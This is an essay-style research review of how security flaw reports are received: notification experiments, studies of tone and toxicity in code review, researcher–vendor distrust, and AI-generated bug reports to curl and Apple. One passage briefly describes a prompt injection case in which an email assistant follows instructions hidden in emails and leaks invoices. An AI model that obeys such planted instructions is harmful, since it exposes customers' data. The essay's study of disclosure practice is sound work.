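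This seems to conflict with the patch records, in which vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC handled. But CERT/CC was dealing with vendors about flaws in their own products, while the CERTs in these experiments had to forward warnings to the operators of individual systems, and many intermediaries didn't pass them on.

The evidence on reminders is mixed too. Li and colleagues found that a second notice did not help. In the German experiment, about 30% of the owners who received a reminder then fixed the problem, compared with 2.4% of the remaining control group over the same period. Some owners told the team that the reminder had made them trust the message more.

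### A friendlier email

In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, a later study, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested six kinds of email on the owners of more than 24,000 domains. Some of the sites exposed their source code to the public, and others ran outdated versions of WordPress, a program for building websites. The six-week campaign began in February 2017. The table leaves out two formatted emails, which did about as well as the plain ones.

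| Email | Exposed source code, fixed | Outdated WordPress, fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, from a named researcher | 25.8% | 16.2% |
| Plain, from "Vulnerability Notification" | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Plain, with a digital signature to prove who sent it | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| Friendly | 20.4% | 15.9% |
| None (control group) | 13.0% | 14.2% |

The friendly email was the closest any of these experiments came to testing tone, and it did slightly worse than the plain email from a named researcher. But it also left out the technical details and asked the owner to name the right person to contact, after which the researchers sent the full report by hand. Owners had to reply before learning what was wrong, which gave them an extra chance to give up, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that step from the effect of friendliness. The friendly group was also the smallest, with 952 domains compared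 with about 3,900 in each of the others.

The team tracked some of its emails with an embedded image that loaded when the recipient opened the message. The image loaded for 10% of the domains whose email went to Google's servers, and for 37% of those using smaller providers. Google's spam filter probably caught many of the warnings. Among owners of sites with exposed source code who opened the email, only about a quarter viewed the full report.

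Among owners who had seen the report, about three-quarters of those whose sites exposed source code fixed the flaw, compared with a little over a third of those with WordPress sites. A site that exposes source code usually has a programmer on staff, while almost anyone can install WordPress and then forget about it. Recipients' technical ability seems to have mattered far more than the differences between the emails.

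Stock and colleagues then tried to reach owners who had not responded. They contacted 364 by post, phone, web form, social media or an email address found by hand. This took about 60 hours and led to 19 repairs.

### Why the studies disagree about reputation

*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a well-known sender's name helps, using websites infected by a criminal network called Asprox. The researchers wrote to the sites' owners and hosting companies as an unknown individual with a Gmail address, as Delft University of Technology, and as StopBadware, an established non-profit that fights malicious software. Each sender covered about 80 sites, and the control group was about as large as all three groups together. The messages were identical except for the sender's address and a link to a page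 of advice.

The reports led to more cleanups than sending no report did, but the team found no evidence that a sender's better reputation helped. Stock and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion two years later, and Maass and colleagues found that the sender could matter.

One reason for the disagreement is sample size. Maass and colleagues had about 1,300 owners for each sender, while Çetin had 80 sites for each. If two of Çetin's senders had truly differed by as much as the computer science and law groups in Germany (54.0% against 59.7%), a standard test would have detected the difference only about one time in nine. Çetin's 2016 result therefore rules out a very large effect of reputation, but not a modest one.

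The studies also used different kinds of evidence. Stock and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on what recipients told them. Fourteen survey answers mentioned an unfamiliar or unproven sender, and one American wrote that he had never heard of Saarland University, where the team worked. Others had taken the email for phishing or remembered bounty hunters pestering them for money. But in the team's experiment, a digital signature did not improve the results, and a named researcher did no better than an automated sender. Of the 193 people who returned the survey, 162 had read the report and fixed the flaw. Doubts about the sender may have made them spend time on checks, such as looking up the university, without preventing the repair.

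Maass and colleagues propose that recipients care less about whether they recognise a sender than about whether the sender could plausibly make trouble for them, as a law group or an angry citizen could. Evidence on stronger measures fits this idea. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied keeping vulnerable systems in quarantine until somebody repairs them, which Maass and colleagues report was more effective than email. The idea doesn't explain why the law group had no advantage when both university groups cited the GDPR without mentioning fines, but it explains the results better than reputation alone. It is also fairly good news for unknown researchers, who can describe a consequence as well as famous ones can.

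### From website owners to AI developers

None of these teams sent an insulting message, so their results can't show whether rudeness makes developers less cooperative. All the notices were private, and nobody threatened to publish anything. The experiments therefore test how to write a report to a developer, but not how to write a public one.

The recipients also ran websites rather than building products. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes disclosing a new vulnerability from notifying people about a known one that they have not yet fixed. Most of these experiments tested notification. The German owners had to change one setting, and the WordPress owners had to install an update. Fixing a prompt injection flaw takes a developer much more work, and the prospect of a fine won't make a complete fix possible.

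A large AI company has lawyers who already know about the GDPR, so mentioning it is unlikely to raise repair rates by 20 points. Delivering a report should be easier at companies with an official reporting channel, though many AI companies have none.

The lesson most likely to hold despite these differences is to state early in the report how the flaw could harm the developer or its customers. In the mailbox example, a researcher could write that the model follows instructions hidden in emails. She could also write that a stranger can obtain a customer's invoices, which may breach data protection law. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second gives triage staff a reason to act quickly and helps them see who else in the company needs to know. It may even affect whether they treat the report as in scope.

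A legal warning works only if the consequence is real. If a researcher describes a jailbreak that produces a rude poem as a data breach, the company's lawyers will notice that it isn't one. An exaggerated warning may also look like a threat, which was one of the things that made owners in the German survey suspicious.

The case for making a report easy to check is weaker but still reasonable. Li and colleagues got their best results with full details in the message, and almost a third of the German owners who explained their trust mentioned being able to verify the sender or the facts. Two-thirds of the owners who fixed the problem had used a free online checker that the team provided, but they chose to use it, so they might have acted anyway. *Make notifications great again* reports no significant gain in repairs from offering some operators a demonstration of their flaw. An AI developer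 may need a way to test a reported flaw more than a website owner does, because some attacks on models work only occasionally.

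## Do rude or condescending messages make developers less cooperative?

A flaw report tells a developer that their work is defective, so it can upset them even if it is polite. If it is rude, the developer might fix the flaw more slowly, or fix it but avoid the researcher afterwards. Most of the research covers messages between programmers on the same project, and only a little of it covers reports from security researchers.

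### What nine maintainers said

The evidence closest to the question comes from GitHub Security Lab, a GitHub team that finds and reports flaws in open-source software. Between November 2020 and March 2021, it interviewed nine open-source maintainers for an hour each. It published the results in *An analysis on developer-security researcher interactions in the vulnerability disclosure process*.

The maintainers generally described their dealings with researchers as positive or pleasant, though some had more mixed experiences. They welcomed criticism they could act on, even if part of it was negative. They tended to ignore personal attacks or tell the sender what kind of discussion they would accept. They overwhelmingly preferred private reports. One recalled people who, with a "triumphant 'lol'", opened a public topic and claimed to have found something.

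It is unclear whether maintainers who ignore a personal attack also ignore the flaw reported with it. The lab says maintainers ultimately act on security notifications, so they may fix the flaw without replying. The "lol" is also hard to interpret, because either the gloating in those reports or the fact that they were public could have annoyed the maintainer.

Polite reports cause stress too. One maintainer's first reaction to any report was "Oh no, how bad is it now?", and the next was to wonder whether to drop paid work to fix it. Another was proud that anyone who looked up an old flaw would see how quickly it had been fixed. Maintainers like this one have a personal stake in how researchers describe them in public write-ups.

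Nine interviews can show what bothers maintainers, but not how common a reaction is or whether it delays repairs. The lab also had an interest in the answers, because it sends flaw reports itself and asked the maintainers about its own report template. It recruited some of the nine from maintainers it had already dealt with, and those who had fallen out with researchers may have been less willing to take part.

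### Are politely discussed problems fixed sooner?

Many software projects keep a public issue tracker, which lists bugs, requests and tasks, each with its own comment thread. In *Software development*, Destefanis, Ortu and colleagues (2016) used software to label about 700,000 comments from 22 open-source projects as polite or impolite. They then compared how long developers took to fix each issue.

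| Comments on the issue | Number of issues | Share | Median time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All polite | 9,269 | 5.3% | Shortest |
| All impolite | 99,501 | 56.9% | In between |
| Some of each | 66,101 | 37.8% | Longest |

The mixed issues took longest, which surprised the team. If impolite comments slowed people down, the times for these issues should have fallen between those of the other two groups. The team suggested that developers spend time steering a mixed conversation back towards politeness, and that people who receive only impolite comments, especially newcomers, may hurry because they feel pushed.

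Discussion length may be a simpler explanation. If each comment is equally likely to be labelled polite or impolite, an issue with two comments has a 50% chance of being mixed, and an issue with ten has a 99.8% chance. Mixed issues therefore tend to have long discussions, and people discuss hard problems at length. Difficulty could also explain the gap between the polite and impolite groups if the politely discussed issues were easier.

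The polite issues may have been more urgent. Destefanis and colleagues found that comments were more polite on issues marked "blocker" or "critical" than on trivial ones. Developers probably fix urgent issues first, so polite issues could be fixed sooner even if politeness had no effect on developers.

Slow repairs can also cause rudeness. People write comments while they wait, and somebody who has waited six months for a fix is likely to be less patient than somebody who has waited a day. The team concludes that politeness "does have an effect" on repair time, but when discussing the study's weaknesses, it more accurately says that it does not claim politeness causes faster repairs.

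By contrast, a related study by many of the same people, *Are Bullies More Productive?* (Ortu, Adams and colleagues, 2015), found that issues with a higher average politeness took longer to fix. Comments expressing joy or love went with shorter repair times, and sad comments with longer ones. The study used a statistical model to account for other features of each issue. *Measuring Affectiveness and Effectiveness in Software Systems* (Destefanis, Ortu and colleagues, 2017) summarises these results.

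The team had not expected this and looked more closely. Issues with extremely polite or extremely impolite comments were often repaired quickly, and typically only two developers had discussed them. This supports the idea that the length of a discussion affects both its tone and the repair time. The study also found that issues were fixed sooner if the last comment was polite, but that comment may often have been a thank-you for the fix.

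*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) still cites the association between positive comments and faster resolution when it recommends a polite tone in code review. The association may be real, but these studies are weak evidence that a polite report will get a flaw fixed sooner.

### How software decides that a comment is rude

Researchers rely on software to rate politeness because nobody can judge 700,000 comments consistently. Destefanis and colleagues used a tool whose creators paid people in the United States to rate more than 10,000 short texts from requests on Wikipedia and the programming site Stack Overflow. The creators then used these ratings to train a program to recognize wording that people consider polite.

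The tool then labeled every comment polite or impolite, with no neutral option, which helps explain why more than half of the issues had only "impolite" comments. One such comment was "Why are you cloning tickets? Don't do that." It is blunt, but few programmers would call it abusive. The study therefore mostly compares polite comments with ordinary or curt ones, and provides little evidence about insults.

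Condescension is probably harder for software to detect than rudeness, because a condescending writer may use polite words. For example, "Perhaps you could kindly test the product before selling it?" contains several conventionally polite words. Destefanis and colleagues acknowledge that their politeness measure has trouble with subtle language such as sarcasm.

Many other studies use sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive, negative and neutral. Sentiment differs from politeness, since a courteous report of a serious flaw may still contain much bad news. *On negative results when using sentiment analysis tools for software engineering research* (Jongeling, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) tested whether four such tools could recognise the feelings in programmers' comments.

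In an earlier study, four people had labelled 392 comments by hand. Their labels were consistent for 265 comments, of which 205 were neutral, 41 positive and 19 negative. On weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, the tools scored between 0.20 and 0.33 against the human labels. The tools agreed even less with each other, scoring from -0.14 to 0.25.

Some of the tools' mistakes are easy to understand. When one developer confirmed that a memory leak was gone and thanked the community, all four human readers rated the message positive, but three tools rated it negative and the fourth rated it neutral. The tools also misread words such as "patch" and "commit", which have emotional associations in everyday English that they lack in programming. Because the sample had only 19 negative comments, the test is better evidence of how often the tools misread ordinary technical talk than of how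 well they detect hostility.

Jongeling and colleagues then compared repair or response times for positive, negative and neutral messages in seven datasets, and found that the conclusion could depend on which tool they used. They also repeated two published studies with a different tool and could not confirm the results. Destefanis and colleagues concede in their 2017 summary that this is a major threat to several of their own studies.

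Newer tools built for programmers' language have not fully solved the problem. Pletea, Vasilescu and Serebrenik found more negative emotion in security discussions on GitHub than in other discussions there. *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* uses the newer tools to repeat that study and another on Stack Overflow questions. It concludes that different tools might still give contradictory results at a fine-grained level, and that they may need retraining for each platform.

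### How programmers react to harsh comments

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers choose the wording. For *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion* (2022), Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues surveyed 93 people who worked in software or were studying it. Participants imagined they had submitted code for review, where a colleague checks it before it joins the product. Each person read two scenarios, one randomly chosen to have constructive feedback and the other destructive feedback.

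The comments came from real open-source projects. One destructive comment was "This is seriously obtuse", while a constructive one told the programmer which check was unnecessary. Participants rated their reactions from -2 to +2. In the table, Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the answers. A value of 0.8 or more counts as a large effect.

| Reaction | Constructive | Destructive | Cohen's d |
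|---|---|---|---|
| The feedback is appropriate | 1.35 | -1.25 | -2.65 |
| Motivated to keep working with this developer | 1.14 | -1.16 | -2.39 |
| Motivated to keep working on the project | 1.16 | -0.30 | -1.58 |
| The feedback would help improve the code | 1.34 | -0.47 | -1.48 |
| Motivated to keep working on the task | 1.11 | -0.13 | -1.25 |
| The feedback is valid | 1.41 | 0.43 | -0.89 |

Participants turned against the reviewer much more than against the task. They considered the destructive comments slightly more valid than invalid. If developers react to flaw reports the same way, an insulting report might still get a flaw fixed, but the developer would be less willing to work with that researcher again.

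The experiment can't show how much of this came from tone. The team used a standard definition of destructive criticism as both inconsiderate and nonspecific, so the harsh comments also contained less useful information. The experiment with friendly emails to website owners had the opposite problem, because its friendly version left out the details. To isolate tone, an experiment would have to give everyone the same technical information and add an insult to half of the messages.

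Participants could also write a reply, and about as many people replied to destructive comments as to constructive ones. Their replies suggest that vagueness was a large part of the problem. Destructive comments received 41 of the 50 replies that asked for more information, while constructive comments received 42 of the 50 that agreed with the criticism. Very few people retaliated. Two replies were sarcastic, two were angry, and eight objected to how the reviewer had written the comment.

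Records of real conversations fit this. Destefanis and colleagues cite a related study of issue trackers in which only 13% of impolite comments were followed by another impolite one. Developers more often replied neutrally or politely. But nearly everyone in the experiment expected a destructive comment to put them in a bad mood, so a researcher who gets a civil answer to a rude message can't assume that the developer didn't mind.

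People also disagree about what is too harsh. One participant found direct wording easier to act on than "sugar-coated expressions". Asked whether they minded inconsiderate feedback if it improved the code, men were almost evenly split, averaging -0.05, while women minded much more, averaging -0.98. Women were also significantly less motivated than men to keep working with a reviewer who had written a destructive comment. The study recruited a small sample through advertisements on social media and in local groups, and participants only predicted how they would react.

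Rude writers may not realise how they come across. Of the 87 participants who received code reviews, 19 said they had received inconsiderate feedback in the past year, but only one participant admitted to giving any. The gap could also arise because a small number of people write most of the harsh comments.

Researchers at Google have studied similar conflicts, which they call "pushback". Murphy-Hill (2022), in *Using research to make code review more equitable*, defines pushback as the perception of "unnecessary interpersonal conflict" while a reviewer is blocking a code change. According to Gunawardena and colleagues, an earlier Google study found that personal attacks and harsh comments were relatively rare in the company's code reviews but had negative consequences when they occurred.

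Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that some groups of programmers receive more pushback than others, and estimated that such pushback takes up more than 1,000 extra engineer hours a day at Google. But pushback depends on how the programmer perceives the conflict and involves a reviewer who is also holding up the work, so it doesn't measure rude wording alone.

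### Does harsh feedback reduce later work?

*Managing by Feedback* (Liu, 2025), an economics paper from Stockholm University, comes closest to measuring how insults affect real programmers. Some software teams on GitHub use scripts that assign reviewers at random to spread the work, so whether a developer gets a harsh reviewer is largely a matter of luck. Liu analysed 3,457 such teams and about 24 million feedback messages from 2017 to 2023.

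A language model labelled each message as toxic or not. Toxic messages include insults, personal attacks and discriminatory remarks, but not blunt criticism of the work. For example, "What's wrong with you to write such bad code?" counts as toxic, but "This is bad code" does not. About 0.21% of messages were toxic.

Liu used how often each reviewer was toxic to other developers to predict how likely a developer was to receive toxic feedback. This method avoids directly comparing developers who did and didn't receive toxic feedback, which would be misleading because weaker programmers might attract more abuse. Researchers use the same method to study court sentences when defendants are randomly assigned to strict or lenient judges.

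In the four weeks after toxic feedback, developers wrote an estimated 43% less new code for the team. The share of their submissions that the team accepted also fell by 9.1 percentage points. The developers did not make up for this with other activities on GitHub, such as answering questions. Respectful criticism did not cause a similar fall in output, and it reduced the quality of new code much less.

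The result for constructive feedback is especially relevant to flaw reports, because a researcher who reports a flaw wants developers to revise existing code. Developers who received specific, actionable comments rewrote 49% more lines of old code. The quality of their new code fell, which Liu attributes to the time they spent on revisions, but this is a drawback mainly for teams that want new features.

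The size of toxic feedback's effect is less certain than its direction. Reviewers at the 90th percentile for toxicity were only 0.2 percentage points more likely to send toxic feedback than those at the 10th. If toxic feedback cuts output by 43%, developers assigned to the more toxic reviewers would write only about 0.1% less code on average. So any other small difference between the two groups of reviewers, such as how much revision they demand, could change the estimate a lot.

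Liu reports that the result holds after accounting for other features of the reviewers' feedback. Much of the variation comes from a few extreme reviewers: the top 5% wrote about 60% of the toxic messages. This concentration helps explain why so many of Gunawardena's participants had received inconsiderate feedback but almost none admitted to giving it.

### From code review to public criticism

The reviewers in Liu's study were mostly senior colleagues with the power to accept or reject a developer's code. An outside researcher doesn't have that power, so engineers may find her insults easier to ignore. But colleagues also have shared work and past favours that can help repair a relationship, while an engineer may know nothing about an outside researcher except her first report. These studies can't show which difference matters more.

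The effect of a rude message also depends on who reads it. A maintainer who wrote most of a project may take an attack on the code personally. At a large AI company, the employee who triages the report probably didn't build the affected system and is paid to handle even unpleasant reports. The company may therefore respond to a rude report about a serious flaw, even if a volunteer would put it aside.

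Fixing an AI flaw can require more cooperation than fixing an ordinary bug, because the developer may need the researcher's exact settings, more examples and help testing a partial fix. If the researcher has insulted the engineers, they might block only the example in her report and avoid asking her for more.

A public write-up usually comes later than any of the messages in these studies. In a coordinated disclosure it appears after the fix, so harsh wording cannot delay the fix. The wording could still affect how the company treats the researcher's next report and, if an AI flaw has been only partly fixed, the remaining work. A public write-up also reaches the company's customers, managers and competitors, which makes an insult more embarrassing and may give the company more reason to defend itself.

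None of these studies measured how developers respond to public write-ups, so any conclusion about them must be inferred from private reports and comments within projects. The most reasonable inference is that personal attacks make developers less willing to work with the person who wrote them, while specific criticism of the product has little or no such effect. There is much less reason to think that rudeness changes how quickly a developer fixes a serious flaw.

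## Why do researchers and developers distrust each other?

Employees who review flaw reports have often read many bad ones, and the researchers who send reports may have had earlier ones ignored. Researchers and companies have complained about each other for decades over ordinary software, and figures support some of these complaints.

### What researchers complain about

In the mid-2010s, a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) surveyed both sides. In NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 92% of the 414 researchers said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, and only 4% usually went straight to the public. Their main complaint was that companies didn't communicate with them. While 95% expected the company to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, only 58% had received such a notice. More than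 a quarter had published a flaw because a response deadline had passed, and another 20% had seriously considered it.

Most of these researchers asked for little. Only 15% expected money, while 70% expected the company to keep in touch. Nearly all wanted some deadline for a fix, but few thought a company should keep to it regardless of circumstances.

About 61% of respondents said their dealings with companies were mostly productive, and about 55% said they were mostly frustrating. They could choose both answers, and at least 15% must have. The group that ran the survey recruited people through the press, social media and personal contacts, and warned that its respondents probably knew more about disclosure than most.

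In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug bounty hunters to list the challenges they faced, asked 159 to rate the importance of each, and interviewed 24. The table shows some of the results.

| Challenge | Listed by (of 56) | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow replies or none | 30 | 0.130 |
| Reward or severity lower than expected | 26 | 0.120 |
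| Too many reports marked as duplicates | 4 | 0.078 |
| Managers who are hard to work with | 23 | 0.044 |
| Limits on publishing | 2 | 0.041 |
| Legal threats | 2 | 0.028 |

The scores come from a model of paired comparisons. One problem's score divided by the sum of both scores estimates the chance that a hunter considers it more important than the other. A hunter would consider slow replies more important than difficult managers about 75% of the time, and more important than legal threats about 82% of the time.

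The category of difficult managers includes those who are disrespectful and those who demand extra work, so its score is some evidence about tone from the researchers' side but does not measure rudeness alone. Many hunters mentioned difficult managers, but they cared much more about getting an answer and a fair rating.

Disputes over a flaw's severity are hard to settle because bounties are usually larger for more severe flaws. A company saves money by lowering the rating, and a researcher may earn more by exaggerating it, so each has a reason to doubt the other's judgement even when both are honest.

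Secrecy rules can make this distrust worse. Apple pays no reward to a researcher who publishes a flaw before it has released a fix, and it usually decides the amount only after the repair. A researcher who wants the reward must usually keep quiet without knowing how much it will be. Apple does allow three weeks to ask for a reassessment, and it says it resolves most reports within 90 days.

Researchers also complain that companies fix flaws quietly and give no credit, but neither survey counted how often this happens. Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* describes a quiet fix in a macOS update of 27 July 2026. Apple fixed several reported flaws and one that its finder had never reported, and the security notes did not make clear how serious the unreported flaw was. Apple owed nobody credit for that flaw, but outsiders had to work out what had changed.

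Delays are easier to measure in open-source projects. Bai and Wu, in *Towards More Effective Responsible Disclosure for Vulnerability Research* (2023), examined 1,818 memory bugs in Linux, a type that often matters for security. Maintainers merged a fix within a day of the original email in 22% of cases and took more than a month in about 8%. These figures probably overstate how responsive maintainers are, because they exclude reports that never led to a fix, including emails nobody answered.

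In a larger set of about 38,000 fixes, reports from universities typically took 3.65 days, and those from companies took 2.72. Bai and Wu found that students often made basic mistakes, such as forgetting to copy in the main mailing list. Longer reports also took more time, partly because they tended to cover several bugs or a complicated one. A student who waits an extra week may blame the maintainers' attitude for a delay caused by how she filed the report.

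### Fear of lawyers

In the NTIA survey, 60% of researchers named possible legal action as a reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw. That figure measures worry, not how many had received a threat. Only two of the 56 bounty hunters listed legal threats as a challenge, but they answered an open-ended question, while the NTIA researchers chose from a list. Hunters also work mainly where a company has invited them. Safe harbor came fifth among the 15 reasons they rated for choosing a programme, so some may avoid legal trouble by staying away from companies that don't offer it.

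The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys security flaws and reports them to vendors. Sabens (2019) wrote in *Of ISOs and Attorneys* that she had handled about 3,500 disclosures for ZDI before a vendor's lawyers got in touch.

In 2017, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) had about 25 flaws to report in a product that had recently changed owners. The new owner's security contact was friendly at first but stopped replying that summer. ZDI kept writing, and in late November it warned that it would publish. The company then revealed that it had already fixed 18 of the flaws. At the end of the year, ZDI published the three that were still unpatched, and the company fixed them in January.

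In April 2018, ZDI sent five more reports to the address the company had given it. The company had abandoned that mailbox without setting up an automatic reply, and ZDI was at first too busy to notice that no one had replied. ZDI published the flaws in September. A few days later, the company's lawyers contacted the lawyers of Trend Micro, ZDI's parent company. The company said it had never seen the reports and had already fixed the flaws. ZDI tested the updates and found that they properly fixed only one of the five.

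ZDI had made a mistake too. Its page layout put its own safety advice under the words "Vendor states", as if the advice had come from the company. Once Sabens could discuss the patches with a senior engineer there, they settled the matter.

Lawyers contacted ZDI only once in 3,500 disclosures, and Sabens does not describe a threat to sue. But ZDI has a large company's lawyers to help it respond. A student who receives the same letter may have to answer it alone, and may delete her findings rather than reply.

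### What developers complain about

There are no comparable figures for developers. NTIA also surveyed 285 companies, but it asked mostly about their own procedures, not how researchers behaved. Tenable's *Tales Of Zero-Day Disclosure*, written from the researchers' side, concedes that a notice of an unfixed flaw can make developers defensive.

The most detailed public record comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has blogged for years about the reports his team receives. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports written by a language model, and that only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. According to Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, more than 15% of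 submissions were real vulnerabilities before the slop arrived.

Three or four people each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report to curl, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If 5% of reports described real vulnerabilities, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours on reports for each real one, compared with 10 to 80 hours if 15% did. Most of the team did not work on curl full time, and Stenberg wrote that some might have only three hours a week for it.

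Stenberg also came to doubt the reporters' motives. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes his complaint that many "try too hard to twist whatever they find" into a critical vulnerability, then argue at length but rarely help to improve the software. In a talk covered by LWN, he said that a form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also said that banned users could open a new account the next day, and that public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

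Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Its programme had led to 81 fixes for real vulnerabilities by mid-2025 and had paid more than $90,000 by the time payments stopped. According to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith.

Developers often suspect that researchers want fame as well as money. The hunters in the 2023 study put money first and rated reputation among the least important benefits of the work. But people may not like to admit they want attention, and the study did not cover companies that publish flaws to advertise their services.

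### From false reports to too many real ones

The share of valid reports at curl was low for a time, then rose. All the figures in the table come from Stenberg's posts except the one for the years before the AI slop reports.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI slop | Fewer than half as many as in 2025 | More than 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
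| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026, from one AI scanner | 45 at once | 11% |

In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. Ending the bounty may have driven away people hoping for easy money. But maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they had seen the same change, so better AI tools probably explain much of it.

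The reports curl received improved, but handling them took no less work. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the team had received three or four reports a week in recent months. At a 5% confirmation rate, that would be one real vulnerability about every six weeks. By May 2026, the team was receiving more than one report a day. At a 15% rate, it would confirm about one vulnerability a week, but the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities had still nearly doubled.

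In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg described the strain. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and he worried about his teammates. He admitted he can't help taking criticism of curl personally, because he made so many of the decisions behind it. Someone in that position may hear a routine report as an accusation, especially after receiving seven others that week.

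The quality of reports has improved, but researchers still exaggerate the problems they find. Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. He was so confident of this that from 26 October 2026 curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more volunteers could help. He accepted that this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

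A few days later, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) said that the team had confirmed five and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. However, the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the share it confirms. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they used the word "vulnerability" much too readily.

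Maintainers' complaint about reports has changed. In 2025, they suspected that a report was invented. In late 2026, Stenberg expected a report to be accurate but far too long, and the flaw to be probably less serious than claimed. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he asked for a short first paragraph, written by a person, that explains the problem.

### Apple's limit on reports

Apple has far more staff than curl, but it also decided it had to restrict reports. It says in its bounty rules that it receives many reports "generated by LLMs and submitted without the required proof or validation by a person", and that investigating them can delay work on serious flaws. For 180 days, it may stop processing reports from anyone who repeatedly sends ineligible ones. Apple had already written in an earlier post that it sometimes received many more submissions than it had expected.

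In June 2026, Apple went further and limited how many reports each researcher can have open. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, researchers who want to send more must request a higher quota, and there is a 30-day cooling-off period.

Bynario, a small Italian security company, sent Apple eight bug reports in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario had filed five reports that year when it reached Apple's submission limit, so it could not report a flaw that might give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Bynario's founder, Alfredo Pesoli, estimated that the flaw was worth $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market.

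The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* is misleading on one point. Sims identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-43760, and Calif's timeline shows that Pesoli and others reported it to Apple before the update of 27 July. University of Michigan's *Update Apple macOS for Root Remote Command Execution Vulnerability* confirms that the update fixed it. If Sims is right, the limit delayed the report, but it still reached Apple in time for that update. None of the accounts gives the length of the delay.

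The case still shows the weakness of limiting the number of reports. The limit treats a company reporting 50 real bugs like a person reporting 50 invented ones, and, as 9to5Mac pointed out, attackers face no such limit. A fairer limit would rise automatically for people whose earlier reports had proved correct, though newcomers would find it harder to be heard.

### Four public quarrels

On 11 January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows 8.1 because the 90-day deadline for fixing it had passed. Microsoft had planned to release the patch two days later and had asked Google to wait. Chris Betz of Microsoft's security response team wrote on the company's blog that the decision felt less like principle and more like a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer for it. Google had followed its stated policy, but waiting two more days would have done users very little harm. The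 next month Google added a 14-day grace period, which would have covered the case. Its 2026 rules drop that period, so the same dispute could happen again.

That August, Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, published a blog post telling customers to stop taking the company's software apart to look for flaws, because their licences did not allow it. She complained that customers and their consultants sent in results from scanning tools that were mostly false alarms. Researchers mocked the post, and Oracle soon deleted it. Edward Screven, another executive, said it did not reflect the company's beliefs or its relationship with its customers. Davidson's complaint about false alarms was much like Stenberg's ten years later, but few people discussed it because she had combined it with a lecture about breach of contract.

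In March 2018, the Israeli company CTS Labs announced 13 flaws in processors made by AMD, after giving AMD about a day's notice. It published a website with dramatic names for the flaws but left out the technical details. CTS stated in a disclaimer that it might have a financial interest in the companies it wrote about. On the same day, Viceroy Research, a firm that bets on falling share prices, declared AMD's shares worthless. Many security experts suspected an attempt to move the share price and doubted the flaws themselves.

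CTS had paid Dan Guido's company to check its work, and he confirmed that the flaws were real. AMD confirmed them a week later, but added that an attacker would already need administrator access to use them, and promised fixes within weeks. CTS's technical chief argued that telling the public at once, without details, puts pressure on a company while giving attackers little help. His argument has some merit, but the short notice and the financial disclaimer gave readers good reason to question his motives.

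FFmpeg is a free library that many programs use to play and convert video, and volunteers do much of the work on it. In 2025 a Google AI system found a flaw in its code for a video format used by 1990s computer games. The volunteers fixed the flaw, but they called the report "CVE slop" on social media. They argued that a company as rich as Google should send a patch or money with its reports, and should not set a 90-day deadline for people working unpaid. Google's defenders replied that the flaw was real and that attackers would not care how old the format was. Both points are reasonable. OpenAI's later Patch the Planet programme partly meets the volunteers' demand by helping with patches.

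In all four cases, the technical claim held up or was hardly in dispute. People argued about timing, motives and who should do the work.

### Does one bad encounter shape the next?

NTIA's working group suggested that each side's prejudices may come from past experience and outlast the conditions that produced them. The group gave this idea as a reason for its survey, but the survey questions did not test it.

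In Sabens's account, for example, the vendor seemed to ignore five reports in 2018. She remembered its silence in 2017 and concluded that it had never really committed to fixing flaws. In fact, nobody was reading the mailbox. If she had trusted the vendor more, ZDI might have tried another address before publishing.

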